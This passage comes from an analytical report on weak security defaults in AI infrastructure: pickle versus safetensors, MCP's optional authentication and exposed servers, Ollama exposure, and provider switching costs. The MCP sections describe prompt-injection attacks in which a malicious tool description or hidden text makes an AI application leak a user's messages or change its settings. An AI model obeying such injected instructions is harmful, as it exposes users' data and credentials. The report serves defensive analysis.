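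Qin and colleagues found a much lower share. Of the 10,023 popular repositories they examined, all created between July 2025 and June 2026, 929 (9.3 percent) contained pickle files. One of these held an OpenAI model with 7.2 million downloads a month.

It is tempting to conclude that pickle's share fell from 45 to 9 percent in about a year, but the two studies counted different things:

| | Kellas and colleagues | Qin and colleagues |
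|---|---|---|
| Repositories | Popular ones of any age | Popular ones less than about a year old |
| Sample | 16,661 in March 2025 | 10,023 created from July 2025 to June 2026 |
| How they identified pickle files | By the ending of the file's name | By its ending, then by scan results or a test |
| Share with pickle files | 44.9% | 9.3% |

The age of the repositories matters most. If every repository in the older sample had stayed popular and kept its files, and the new repositories had joined them, about 8,400 of the 26,700 repositories, or 31 percent, would contain pickle files, even though few new publishers used the format.

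How each study identified files also matters. Qin and colleagues started with 10,125 suspicious files and ruled out 580 that did not need pickle. Kellas and colleagues relied on file names alone, so they may have counted some harmless files.

No comparable figure exists for repositories created in 2022, so the speed of the change is uncertain. But safetensors had only just become available then and PyTorch's own format was pickle, so pickle's share among new models must have been far above 9 percent. *CryptoTensors* (2025) also reports that many leading models are now released in safetensors by default. Publishers of new models have largely switched, though most old files remain in their original format.

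### What happened when owners were offered a conversion

Hugging Face's online conversion tool copies the weights from an old PyTorch file into a new safetensors file and sends it to the model's owner as a pull request, a proposed change that the owner can accept with a click. *An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions* (Casey, Damian and colleagues, 2025) examined these requests in 35,094 repositories. Owners had accepted only 13.9 percent and left 83.5 percent open. The acceptance rate rose from 12.7 percent in 2023 to 30.6 percent in 2024.

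An owner may leave a request open without having decided to refuse it. Anyone can ask the tool to convert anyone else's public model, so many owners received a file they had not asked for, and some had probably stopped checking their repositories. Owners accepted 93 percent of the requests that Hugging Face's own staff made.

Some owners had practical objections. Casey and colleagues found 27 requests with comments from at least two people, and a central concern was whether the new file worked. Developers reported converted files that crashed, would not load or gave worse results. In one case, the file seemed to produce the original model's output rather than that of the owner's improved version.

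The researchers worry that safetensors itself may sometimes damage a model. A faulty conversion seems a more likely cause, because the format only stores numbers. For example, some models use one set of numbers in two places, which safetensors handles differently from PyTorch.

The conversion service was also vulnerable, because it had to open each pickle file to convert it. In February 2024, the security company HiddenLayer showed that an attacker could hijack the service with a malicious pickle file.

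Developers gave different reasons for switching to safetensors. When one owner asked what the point of the format was, another developer replied that much faster loading mattered more than the added security. Hugging Face's developers instead stressed what an attacker could do with a pickle file.

Casey and colleagues also followed 1,032 older repositories that were still active in 2024. Of those that used the conversion tool, 98.7 percent kept the original pickle file next to the new one. Keeping it helps people with old software and is harmless if the owner is honest and nobody tampers with the file. But as long as reputable publishers offer pickle files, users have little reason to be suspicious of one from a stranger.

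### Was this lock-in?

Flair meets all three conditions of the test for lock-in. A safer loader existed, and Flair's maintainers knew about it, because they had to write code to turn it off. They kept the old behaviour because their existing models depended on it.

An owner of an abandoned repository who never saw the conversion request does not meet the second condition, and one who saw it but didn't bother to click was held back more by inertia than by the difficulty of switching. The test also doesn't cover researchers who need to save a whole model object or its training state, because safetensors is not a full replacement for them.

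Publishers of new models were not locked into pickle for long, mainly because they could adopt safetensors without waiting for users to update their software. A publisher could offer a model in both formats, and a program could make the second copy automatically. Web authors in 2000 also had to support two systems, but they had to write their code twice.

Safetensors also gave publishers a selfish reason to adopt it. A safe file mostly benefits the people who download it, but faster loading helped the publisher too, and the conversion tool made switching easier. An equally safe format that loaded slowly might have spread much less.

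Two organisations' control over so much of what developers used also helped. Hugging Face ran the main site for sharing models and wrote popular software for loading them, and PyTorch could change the default for most of the field in one release. However, PyTorch's change in version 2.6 cannot have started the move to safetensors, which had been gaining ground since 2023. Casey and colleagues' data ended in August 2024, five months before that release. The new default mainly protected people who still opened pickle files.

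On 8 April 2026, Hugging Face transferred safetensors to the PyTorch Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source projects. According to Hugging Face's *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation* (2026), the Linux Foundation now holds the trademark and the code repository, while two Hugging Face developers still lead the daily work. In the Linux Foundation's *PyTorch Foundation Announces Safetensors as Newest Contributed Project* (2026), its technology chief for AI, Matt White, called safetensors "a de facto standard for open-weight model distribution". White has an interest in saying so, but pickle's low share among new models supports his claim.

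Saving a model is still less safe by default than loading one. According to PyTorch's documentation from May 2026, `torch.save` uses pickle unless the developer chooses otherwise. Hugging Face is working with PyTorch's developers so that PyTorch may use safetensors to save models. Until then, people who save models the default way will keep creating pickle files.

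## What happened when AI agents' tool protocol launched without authentication?

Publishers could abandon pickle on their own, but both ends of a connection have to adopt a change to a protocol. Anthropic launched the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in November 2024 without rules for authentication (checking who is making a request). The project added a login method four months later and has tightened it three times since, but never made it compulsory. In 2026, researchers were still finding thousands of MCP servers that accepted requests from anyone.

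### What happens when an assistant uses a tool

Suppose someone asks an AI assistant whether they are free on Friday. The assistant can check their calendar if its application contains an MCP client and the calendar has an MCP server, a program that offers the calendar's functions as tools. Guo, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *A Measurement Study of Model Context Protocol Ecosystem*, describe the exchange, which in a simple case works like this:

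1. The client sends the server a request called `tools/list`.
2. The server returns the name, description and inputs of each tool, such as `find_events` and `delete_event`.
3. The application gives this list to the model along with the user's question.
4. The model chooses `find_events` and fills in the date.
5. The client sends that choice to the server in a `tools/call` request.
6. The server searches the calendar and returns the events, which the model uses to write its answer.

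The main part of the request in step 5 looks like this:

```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 1,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "find_events",
    "arguments": { "date": "2026-12-11" }
  }
}
```

These lines don't identify the user. The permissions behind the server determine what the call can do. According to the Model Context Protocol project's security guidance, a local server runs on the user's computer with the same privileges as the AI application. A malicious server could therefore read or delete the user's files.

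A remote server reaches the calendar with a stored password or a token (a temporary digital pass). Wiz's *The risk hiding behind exposed MCP servers* describes servers that require no credentials from the caller but use their own stored credentials to log in to the system behind them. Anyone who finds such a server can use its owner's access.

Censys' *MCP Servers on the Internet* points out that MCP servers usually belong on the user's computer or a trusted network. The lack of authentication was reasonable when an application started a local server itself, because there were no strangers to keep out. It became dangerous when developers put servers on the open internet.

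### How rivals came to share the protocol

Connecting ten AI applications to twenty services could once have taken 200 pieces of software. With a shared protocol such as MCP, it takes 30, one for each application and service. AlgeriaTech attributes MCP's appeal to this saving and reports that OpenAI adopted the protocol in March 2025, four months after its launch. *MCP Poses Security Risks* reports that Microsoft had also adopted it by that spring, and TechInformed notes that Google's Gemini supports it.

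In December 2025, Anthropic donated MCP to the Agentic AI Foundation, which is part of the Linux Foundation, according to Tom's Hardware. Anyone who wants to change the protocol writes a proposal, which core maintainers accept or reject. Lead maintainers can veto their decisions. MCP has formal governance and a detailed specification, but it is still a de facto standard because no standards body has approved it.

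In July 2026, Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reported more than 400 million monthly downloads of MCP's software libraries, four times the level at the start of the year. Such counts usually include automatic downloads by companies' build systems, so they don't show how many people use MCP.

### Five versions in twenty months

The first version of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) left authentication entirely to the people who built each server (Dhamsania, 2026, *MCP has tightened its authentication rules four times*). The March 2025 changelog (Model Context Protocol, 2025) introduced a framework based on OAuth 2.1, a common way to let one program act for a person on another service. The user logs in on that service's own page and approves the request. The AI application then receives a token to send with each call and never learns the password.

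The June 2025 version dealt with servers that misuse tokens. Suppose a user connects an assistant to a company's payroll server and to a weather server run by a criminal. If the weather server receives a token that also works for payroll, the criminal can use it to get into the payroll server. The June version required clients to specify which server they wanted each token for, according to its changelog (Model Context Protocol, 2025). A payroll server that checks this will reject a token meant for the weather server.

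The November 2025 version changed how an application identifies itself to a login service it has never used before. Applications had been able to register separately with each service. Under the new recommended method, an application's maker publishes a description at a web address and uses that address as the application's identity everywhere. This created a new risk, because the login service has to open an address supplied by a stranger. According to the project's security guidance, that address could lead to a private page inside the service's own network.

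In July 2026, Model Context Protocol (2026) announced a fix for another attack, in which a criminal tricks an application into sending one login service's approval code to a different service. Applications must now check which service issued the code, but they can do this only if the service includes its name, which the specification recommends but does not require.

The July version also removed MCP's built-in sessions, which let a server keep track of a client between requests. A server that needs to store something, such as a shopping basket, now gives the client an identifier to send back with later requests. Attackers can no longer hijack the built-in sessions, but a badly written server might give access to the basket to anyone who guesses its identifier.

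Another change requires clients to name the tool in both the body of each remote request and a header that security software can read quickly. If the server does not compare the two, an attacker could name a permitted tool in the header and a forbidden one in the body. The internet company Akamai identified this as one of several new risks, according to SC Media's *Model Context Protocol overhaul introduces new security challenges for developers* (2026). Kale (2026), in *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential*, similarly argued that the new version moved enforcement from the protocol to developers.

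The MCP project's current guidance still addresses "MCP servers that implement authorization", which means that authorization is optional. Some accounts make the rules sound stricter. *MCP Poses Security Risks* implies that authentication stopped being optional in March 2025, and SC Media reported that the July 2026 version mandates OAuth 2.1.

### How many servers answer anyone?

Several security companies have searched the public internet for MCP servers. Knostic found 1,862 using Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices. It checked 119 by hand, and all of them listed their tools without authentication. The scan took place no later than August 2025, when Anvilogic's *No Auth, No Control* (2025) summarised it.

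Censys ran a larger scan in 2026 and found 12,520 exposed MCP servers (Backlist, *Censys found 12,520 exposed MCP servers*, 2026). Wiz examined companies' cloud systems instead, and ThreatCluster's *Critical Vulnerabilities in Exposed MCP Servers Threaten Sensitive Data* (2026) reports the results.

| Reported | Company | What it examined | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Knostic | 119 of the 1,862 servers it found | All 119 listed their tools to anyone |
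| May 2026 | Censys | Servers across the internet | 12,520 servers, at 8,758 addresses, let anyone connect |
| July 2026 | Wiz | Companies' cloud systems | One in six had an exposed server, and 70% of exposed servers gave anyone their full list of tools |

Two other searches counted only open servers, so they don't show what share of servers are open. TrendAI's *MCP Security* reported 492 with neither authentication nor encryption, and Bitsight's *It's 2 AM* reported hundreds.

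Knostic's sample was small, but it suggests that few of the servers it was drawn from required a login. If one in 40 had, a random sample of 119 would have had only about a 5 percent chance of including none of them. However, a server that demands a login before it responds may be harder to recognise as an MCP server, so scans like this probably overstate the share of servers that are open.

Censys found almost seven times as many servers as Knostic, but the companies used different methods and MCP grew quickly between the two scans, so the higher count doesn't mean security got worse. The drop from 100 percent in Knostic's sample to 70 percent in Wiz's also doesn't show that the new rules worked, because Wiz studied a different group of servers.

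A public list of tools is not always a security problem either, since a company might deliberately let anyone use a server that searches its published documentation. The danger depends on what the tools do and whose credentials they use, and these totals don't include that information.

Knostic and Bitsight both blamed the specification for making authentication optional. Both companies sell security products and have an interest in drawing attention to the problem, but their explanation is plausible because developers can get a server working without a login, and many don't add one later.

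Many developers are also slow to update their servers. Guo and colleagues studied 8,060 servers listed in online marketplaces and found that developers had updated only 40.9 percent of them in the previous 90 days. The researchers also classed 21.9 percent as inactive for more than a year, which is hard to believe because MCP was only about a year old.

### The dispute over local mode

In April 2026, the security company OX Security criticised the way applications start local servers. An application usually finds the necessary command in a settings file like this one:

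```json
{
  "command": "npx",
  "args": ["example-calendar-server"]
}
```

The `npx` tool can download and run a program. MCP's official libraries run whatever command the application gives them. If someone replaces that command with one that steals files, the application may report that no MCP server started, but the command will already have stolen the files.

OX Security's *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers* describes several ways to exploit this. Some AI products had web pages where a stranger could enter the command. In Windsurf, a programming tool, hidden instructions in outside text could change the settings without the user doing anything. OX's researchers ran commands on six companies' live systems and got a test entry into nine of eleven MCP directories.

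OX wanted Anthropic to change the official libraries, for example by allowing only approved commands. Anthropic refused. flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report* quotes the company's January 2026 reply: "we believe that this design does represent a secure default." The makers of LangChain and FastMCP, two popular tools for building AI software, also declined to treat the behaviour as a flaw in their own products.

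The Model Context Protocol project's security policy explains this position. A local server is a program the user has chosen to run, so a malicious one can already do whatever the user can. The policy warns that local mode "is not a sandbox", meaning it does not confine the server. If an application offers to install a local server with one click, the project's guidance requires it to show the full command and get the user's approval first.

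Anthropic's argument is sound for someone who picks a program to run on their own computer. It is weaker for a company whose website passes a stranger's text to MCP's libraries, because its developers may not realise that this lets the stranger run commands. SecurityWeek's *‘By Design’ Flaw in MCP Could Enable Widespread AI Supply Chain Attacks* said it was fair to hold developers responsible for what they build, and noted that GitHub had withstood OX's tests. But the number of successful attacks showed that many developers were not taking the necessary precautions.

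OX's preferred remedy, a list of approved commands, also has limits. Upsonic already had such a list, but OX reported that attackers could get around it by passing harmful instructions to an approved command, `npx`. SecurityWeek reports that OX also suggested a "dangerous mode" that developers would have to turn on, much like `weights_only=False` in PyTorch. That would at least warn developers, though Flair's maintainers turned off PyTorch's protection when it got in their way.

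Local mode has no equivalent of safetensors, because it exists to run programs. A safer version can only restrict which programs run or what they can access.

OX's estimate of up to 200,000 vulnerable servers is uncertain. The company found about 7,000 publicly accessible servers, but a stranger who can reach a server can't necessarily choose the command its owner runs.

### What the NSA recommended

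In May 2026, the US National Security Agency published the guidance *Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, which calls the protocol a de facto standard and compares it to early web protocols because its designers left so many security decisions to the people who used it. The agency found that many servers had no authentication, and that those with it often gave every user the same powers. It also criticised the specification for recommending but not requiring that tokens expire.

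The guidance describes an attack that a login would not have prevented. Researchers connected an AI application to a trusted WhatsApp server and to a malicious server of their own. The malicious server offered a harmless tool when the user installed it, then changed the tool's description after its second use. Hidden instructions in the new description, a form of prompt injection, made the application hand over the user's WhatsApp messages. The user had approved both servers, and many applications do not ask for approval again when a tool changes.

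The NSA advised organisations to confine each tool to the files and networks it needs, treat all tool output as untrusted, and keep detailed records of tool calls. It also told them to scan their networks for MCP servers, since employees might have set some up without permission. These measures can work with any version of the protocol, but each organisation has to carry them out itself.

### Retiring old features

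The maintainers of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) used to remove features abruptly. For example, they added a way to send several requests together in March 2025 and dropped it in June. In July 2026, they adopted a deprecation policy that keeps a feature in the specification for at least twelve months after they mark it as deprecated, meaning due for removal. Official libraries must also mark the feature as deprecated.

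The old way for applications to register with login services is now deprecated. Deprecated features normally stay in the specification for at least twelve months, so this one will remain until at least July 2027. It could stay much longer, because the maintainers still have to decide to remove it after that. They can shorten the wait to as little as ninety days if a feature has a serious security flaw that nobody can fix in place.

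The maintainers' deprecation policy is a compromise. Sudden removals break working software, but some large companies complained that supporting old versions forever was "corrosive tech debt". TC39 could not make the same compromise for JavaScript, whose old features have no removal date. Zuplo reports that no MCP feature has yet completed the deprecation process. The maintainers deleted sessions in July 2026 without deprecating them first.

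Removing an old feature can take more than a year. The project replaced one connection method in March 2025, but it was still in the specification in July 2026. Under the project's policy, the maintainers could remove it after three more months, but in the release announcement they promised to wait a year (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

Features can also remain in use after they are removed from the specification, because library makers can keep supporting older versions, and a server that nobody updates will still work with clients that accept its version. The policy only retires features, so it cannot fix the lack of authentication, which is a missing requirement.

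### Ollama and the missing login

Ollama is a popular program for running AI models on one's own computer. It accepts requests in its own format and in OpenAI's, and has no built-in login. By default, it accepts connections only from the same computer, so a new installation is not open to the internet. But the SANS Internet Storm Center, which monitors attacks, says people often expose it by accident. For example, someone who changes the network setting to reach the model from a laptop may also let anyone on the internet connect.

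*OllamaDrama* (Elzer, Johansen and Vasilomanolakis, 2026) reports that Shodan lists nearly 20,000 exposed Ollama servers, and cites a study by Xu and colleagues that counted 152,137 over 362 days. The second figure is a running total, so it includes servers that were online only briefly and may count a computer again if its address changed.

Elzer and colleagues put four imitations of such servers online for 84 days in the summer of 2026 to find out who would contact them. They received 290,887 requests from 2,793 addresses. Most came from automated programs looking for servers and listing their models, and one address sent more than a fifth of the total. Some visitors tried to install software for mining cryptocurrency or to make the server contact other machines. The imitations did not run a model, so the study shows what attackers attempted but not how often they succeed against real servers.

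Shared standards make these searches easier. SANS found scanners that look for AI servers by sending OpenAI's standard request for a list of models, which works on dozens of programs besides Ollama. Wiz likewise noted that one simple client can query any MCP server.

Ollama's default network setting is safe, but it is the only barrier. If the program required a password for outside connections, one mistaken setting would not be enough to expose a model.

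### What new versions could not reach

JavaScript stagnated, but MCP's maintainers published five versions in twenty months. Official libraries for four programming languages supported the July 2026 version on the day it came out, and Amazon, Google and Microsoft endorsed it. The revisions gave competing companies a common login method and fixed flaws in it, which no company could easily have done alone.

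But a new version does not protect a server until its owner installs it and turns on the login. Most open servers probably do not meet the three-part test for lock-in. Inertia is a better explanation than network effects for why they stay open, because an owner can add a login without waiting for other owners, provided that users' applications support it, and some owners may not know that their server is public.

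The maintainers could require authentication for remote servers but not for local ones. Companies would then have a clear rule to check before buying or approving a server, but the rule would not affect servers their owners had forgotten.

The makers of AI applications could put more pressure on server owners by warning users before connecting to a remote server that doesn't require a login, as Chrome now does before it opens an HTTP page. They would need an exception for servers that are meant to be public. Attackers could still ignore the warning or write their own client, so an exposed server would stay open until its owner secured it or turned it off.

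## How hard is it to leave a dominant AI provider?

A developer who dislikes an AI provider's defaults may be able to switch to a similar model from another company. Web authors in 2003 could not abandon Internet Explorer in the same way, because most of their visitors used it. Developers who buy AI models on an open marketplace often switch within weeks, although large companies probably take longer. Switching does not help if every provider has copied the same default.

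### No AI company has Internet Explorer's share

Nobody publishes a full count of which AI models businesses use. Some of the best public data come from OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can buy access to hundreds of models through one account and switch between them by editing one piece of text. In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) studied OpenRouter and customer data from Microsoft's cloud service, Azure.

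Anthropic, Google and xAI each led OpenRouter in token usage at some point in 2025, and the leader usually had between 25 and 50 percent of the total. Usage shifted even faster between individual models. The ten most popular models in December accounted for about 60 percent of usage, up from about 30 percent in September, and none of them had been available in February.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet's share of spending on OpenRouter briefly came close to Internet Explorer's level. In February 2025, it took 83 percent of what OpenRouter's customers spent on models but handled only 47 percent of tokens, according to *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026). It lost three quarters of its revenue share within four weeks after Anthropic released its successor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Demirer and colleagues found that use of the old model fell almost as much as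 use of the new one rose, so most of these customers apparently stayed with Anthropic.

Since then, the leading American companies' share of usage on OpenRouter has dropped sharply. Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, estimates that the share held by closed models (those that outsiders cannot download) from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI fell from 62 percent in January 2026 to 23 percent in July. The companies lost share without customers leaving in large numbers. Use of their closed models grew almost fortyfold between January 2025 and July 2026, but use of other models grew faster.

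| Date | Leader | Share | What the share measures | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2002 | Internet Explorer | 96% | Visitors to StatMarket's customers' sites | Bekker |
| February 2025 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 83% | Spending on OpenRouter | Zhang and colleagues |
| During 2025 | Whichever AI company was largest | 25–50% | Tokens on OpenRouter | Demirer and colleagues |
| July 2026 | Closed models from four US companies combined | 23% | Tokens on OpenRouter | Taboga |

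OpenRouter is a small part of the market. It handled a little over 100 trillion tokens in 2025, about as many as Azure's AI service processed in three months of that year. Its customers are mostly young technology companies that want to be able to switch. Its data leave out AI companies' own products, such as ChatGPT, and large companies with negotiated contracts. The data are therefore better evidence of what developers do when switching is easy than of who dominates AI as a whole.

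### The developer chooses the model

A web page had to work in whichever browser its visitors used. If 95 percent of them used Internet Explorer, the page's author could not make them switch to Firefox, and a page that failed in Internet Explorer lost most of its audience.

The developer of an AI application usually chooses the model, and its users may never learn which one it is. An online shop can replace the model behind its help page overnight without asking customers to install anything. The shop gains little from using the same model as other shops, apart from the tools and advice that accumulate around a popular product, so the network effect is much weaker than it was for browsers.

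The shop can also use several providers at once, which economists call multi-homing. It might send simple questions to a cheap model and difficult ones to a better model from another company. *Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025) found that applications on OpenRouter commonly used more than one model.

Azure's customers were less willing to try new models. Demirer and colleagues found that the share of firms using more than one model in a month rose from about 25 percent in mid-2023 to about 50 percent in mid-2025. But most of the firms with several models still sent more than 90 percent of their usage to one of them, which suggests they were mainly experimenting. Nearly all the widely used models on Azure came from OpenAI, so a firm with two models often had only one supplier. But even a small trial of a rival's model makes leaving easier, because the firm has already done some of the work of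 switching.

Companies that make tools for AI applications are more like web authors. A calendar company's customers choose their own AI assistants, so its MCP server has to work with the popular ones. If the most popular assistant could not log in to servers, the company would have to run its server without a login or lose the customers who use that assistant.

### How quickly developers move

Zhang and colleagues followed 62 models that were among the most capable available when they appeared on OpenRouter. The typical model lost half its revenue share in the twelve weeks after its fourth week on sale. About four fifths of the share lost in the first year went to newer models from other companies, and between a tenth and a third went to the original developer's own newer models, depending on the estimation method.

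Developers do not all switch on the day a better model appears. In the researchers' estimate, about 12 percent of the remaining shift happens each week, so the proportion complete after `n` weeks is:

`1 − 0.88ⁿ`

A leading model is estimated to lose about a third of its share in three weeks and half in five and a half. The speed depends on the task. In programming, where a more capable model makes a large difference, a leading model's share halved in about nine weeks. In role-play it took 29 weeks, and in translation there was no measurable decline.

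A model's share could fall because the applications that use it lose customers, even if no developer changes models. To check this, the researchers examined 277 applications and found that models lost share within individual applications. A leading new model typically became one of an application's ten most-used models about a week after arriving on OpenRouter.

Providers also force developers to change models by retiring old ones. Across 141 model versions from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral, the median time from release to shutdown was 16 months. An AI company can stop running a closed model whenever its contracts allow, whereas Microsoft could not switch off the copies of Internet Explorer 6 on people's computers. Even developers who stay with one provider must therefore change models every year or two, which gives them a reason to keep their programs easy to move.

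### Four formats with nearly the same contents

Different request formats are now a small obstacle. Peng Ding of the University of Chicago compared two formats from OpenAI with Anthropic's and Google's, and concluded that they express mostly the same things under different names. Ding (2026), in *LLM-Rosetta*, gives examples such as these:

| | Chat Completions | Responses | Anthropic's Messages | Google's format |
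|---|---|---|---|---|
| The conversation | `messages` | `input` | `messages` | `contents` |
| A request to use a tool | `tool_calls` | A separate item | A block within a message | `functionCall` |
| The model's reasoning | No field | A separate item | `thinking` | `thought` |

Ding designed a neutral format in the middle, so that each existing format needs only one converter. As with MCP, this saves a lot of work: ten formats need ten converters instead of 45 direct translators. A request from a program written for OpenAI to a model from Anthropic goes through these steps:

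1. The OpenAI converter rewrites the request in the neutral format.
2. The Anthropic converter turns the result into a request that Anthropic accepts.
3. Anthropic's reply passes through the same converters in the opposite order.

The neutral format has nine types of content, including text, images, tool calls and reasoning. Anthropic's `thinking` and Google's `thought`, for example, both become its reasoning type. Replies are harder to translate than requests because they usually arrive in fragments. Anthropic's format marks where each block of a reply starts and ends, but with Chat Completions the converter has to infer those boundaries from the fields in each fragment.

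Ding's software passed all 1,364 of its tests. Most checked individual converters, for instance by translating a request into the neutral format and back and comparing the result with the original. Only 10 tested translation between different companies' formats, which is harder and matters most to someone changing providers. Ding also wrote the tests alongside the software, so they could share its mistakes. The software did pass six tests from Open Responses that Ding had not written. Argonne National Laboratory in the United States uses the software to give researchers access to several providers, and early versions there revealed problems that the tests had missed, such as fragments arriving in an unexpected order.

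Each translation takes less than a ten-thousandth of a second, so speed is not a reason to avoid it. But like Anthropic's compatibility layer, the software drops any feature that the other format lacks, although it does record a warning. Ding lists no fields in the neutral format for content filters or data storage. A developer who moves a program this way could therefore lose a safety setting unless someone reads the warnings.

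### What still ties a developer to a provider

Translating a request does not make two models behave alike. Developers often spend weeks adjusting a prompt (the text that tells a model what to do) until one model follows it reliably, and another model may interpret the same words differently. Taboga lists collections of prompts and tests among the things that make it costly to leave, along with conversation histories, connected tools and the permissions that go with them. Fine-tuning and discounts can have the same effect:

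| Tie | What moving requires |
|---|---|
| Prompts and tests written for one model | Rewriting some prompts and testing the new model on real tasks |
| A fine-tuned model, which the developer has trained further on their own examples | Repeating the training elsewhere, since a closed model's weights stay with its provider |
| Stored conversations and memories | Exporting them, if the provider allows it, and checking that the new model can use them |
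| Connected accounts and tools | Granting access again and reviewing the permissions |
| Company approval | New legal, security and privacy reviews |
| Discounts for large customers | Negotiating a new contract, perhaps before the old one ends |

There are few good measurements of how hard it is to switch providers, but prices offer some indirect evidence. Demirer and colleagues found that models anyone could download cost about 90 percent less than closed models with similar test scores, yet had less than half of OpenRouter's usage throughout 2025. Some developers may have stayed with closed models because switching was too much trouble. Others may have found the closed models better at their particular task, or wanted more privacy or customer support.

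Developers seem to care more about which model they use than about who runs it. According to *State of AI* (2026), a report based on OpenRouter's data, a model that costs 10 percent less has only 0.5 to 0.7 percent more usage. But when several companies run the same downloadable model, Demirer and colleagues estimate that a 10 percent price cut by one of them goes with about 11 percent more usage. Some of that response comes from OpenRouter, which can automatically send requests to a cheaper company. Still, the contrast suggests that developers on OpenRouter pass up cheaper options mainly because models differ, rather than because connecting to a new company takes work.

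Whether switching is worthwhile depends heavily on a company's size. If testing and adapting to a new model costs $10,000 and the switch cuts the monthly bill by 30 percent, a company that spends $50,000 a month recovers the cost in about three weeks. One that spends $500 a month needs more than five years, by which time the provider will probably have retired the new model too. Taboga reports that the startup Lindy moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek to save several million dollars.

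Large organisations have more to gain from switching, but they have to consult more people first. Banks, hospitals and public bodies usually need a supplier that documents how it handles data and accepts legal responsibility if something goes wrong. Some will not send data to a Chinese company because Chinese law requires companies to cooperate with the state. These customers are mostly absent from OpenRouter, so its half-life of five and a half weeks is probably too short for them.

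### Can AI agents do the work of moving?

In *LLM Agents Are the Antidote to Walled Gardens* (2026), Samuele Marro and Philip Torr of the University of Oxford expect AI agents to make lock-in much weaker. In their view, companies have kept customers partly by making it expensive to connect to rival services. Agents can now write the code that translates between two services, and if a service has no API, they can operate its website as a person would. The paper cites a test of tasks on realistic websites, in which the best agents' success rate rose from about 9 percent in 2023 to 72 percent in January 2026, compared with 78 percent for people.

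The strongest evidence for this view comes from Jarred Sumner, who used AI to rewrite all of Bun, a program he created to run JavaScript outside the browser. He had written Bun in Zig, a language that leaves programmers to manage memory themselves, and small mistakes kept causing crashes. Rust prevents many of these mistakes, but Bun had 535,496 lines of Zig, and Sumner estimated that a small team would need a full year to rewrite them.

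In May 2026, Sumner had copies of an unreleased Claude model rewrite Bun in Rust in 11 days. At first, up to 64 copies worked at once, translating 1,448 files as literally as possible. For each piece of code, two other copies looked for mistakes without seeing the reasoning of the copy that wrote it. The agents then corrected the code until it passed Bun's existing tests, which made about a million checks. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) discloses that he works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in 2025.

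Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, has used the rewritten version of Bun since June. Sumner wrote that Claude Code started 10 percent faster on Linux but that otherwise hardly anyone noticed the change. That prompted Willison to check his own copy, where he found a version of Bun that was not yet available to the public, which supports Sumner's account. Sumner still had to monitor the agents for most of the 11 days of the rewrite. When he found a problem, he had Claude change the process that produced the code instead of correcting the code by hand.

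Speed matters because a program keeps changing while people rewrite it. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* describes how a rewrite estimated at nine months can take more than two years, because programmers add features to the old version that the new one must then copy. An 11-day rewrite largely avoids this problem.

But Sumner changed a program's language, which is easier to check than a change of AI model. Bun's tests were in a third language, TypeScript, so they worked on both the old and new versions. A shop that replaces the model behind its help page has to judge whether the new one is as polite, accurate and careful with refunds. Agents can help write and run tests for this, but somebody still has to decide what counts as a good answer. An agent also cannot sign a contract for a bank or take legal responsibility for the bank's data.

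Marro and Torr acknowledge several risks. A malicious web page can trick an agent into revealing a password, and an agent that converts data can leave out a field unnoticed. Website owners may block agents or forbid them in their terms of service. Lock-in could also move "from the API level to the model and agent-framework level". A company that depends on one provider's agents to connect all its software may find those agents hard to replace.

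AI rewriting could remove weak defaults from old programs, just as the move to Rust let the compiler catch many of Bun's memory errors, but it won't do so automatically. Sumner asked for as few changes in behaviour as possible, which is sensible when millions of people depend on a program. An agent following that instruction would probably keep unsafe settings too.

### When the default moves with the user

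Suppose every provider accepts a format that lets an AI agent spend a customer's money without approval unless the developer adds a line requiring approval. A developer who doesn't know about that line could try ten providers in an afternoon and get the same weak default from each.

If one provider required approval by default, existing programs would stop and wait for an approval they had no way to give, and their developers could move to a competitor the same day. Easy switching would therefore make it riskier for a single provider to tighten a shared default. Microsoft's engineers had a similar reason to copy Netscape's looser rules for frames in 1996, when users could easily go back to Netscape.

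Providers already copy one another's formats. Ding notes that most newer ones, including Cohere, Mistral, xAI and DeepSeek, use one of the four formats in his study, most often Chat Completions. What happens to a weak default when a developer changes providers depends on where it comes from:

| Origin of the default | Example | After the developer changes providers |
|---|---|---|
| The provider | OpenAI stores replies unless told not to | The new provider's policy applies |
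| The model | The model sometimes obeys instructions hidden in a document | The risk may rise or fall |
| The format | Programs put strangers' text in the same message as the user's request | Nothing changes |
| The developer's code | The shop pays refunds without an employee's approval | Nothing changes |

Competition can improve providers' policies and models if customers can tell which providers' are safer. It does much less to improve the format and the developer's own code, because these stay the same when the developer switches providers.

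Translation software could help with both. Argonne's researchers reach every provider through a single gateway, so the gateway's operators could add a filter or an approval step once and apply it to all of them. But a mistake in a popular gateway would spread just as widely. LiteLLM, for example, uses Chat Completions as a common format to connect programs to more than 100 providers. If it dropped a safety setting during translation, switching among those providers might not restore it.

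## How long could a weak AI default last, and would it matter in the long run?

A weak default that every AI provider has copied can outlast any single provider. Judging by the earlier cases, it might last anywhere from two years to more than thirty. That is long enough for a lot of harm, but far short of the permanent lock-in that some philosophers write about. Only a few kinds of default could plausibly lead to such lock-in.

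### How long the earlier defaults lasted

The lifetimes below run from the first safer option to the date when it became the default:

| Weak default | Safer option existed | Became the default | Lifetime | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Browsers accept third-party cookies | 1997 | 2003 in Safari, not yet in Chrome | 6 years in Safari, 29 so far in the main browsers without a change | Tracking across sites in Chrome |
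| Browsers open HTTP pages without asking | 1994 | 2026 in Chrome | 32 years | An exemption for private addresses |
| Korean banks require special plug-ins | 2000 | 2015, when regulators dropped the rule | 15 years | Security programs that customers still had to install in 2025 |
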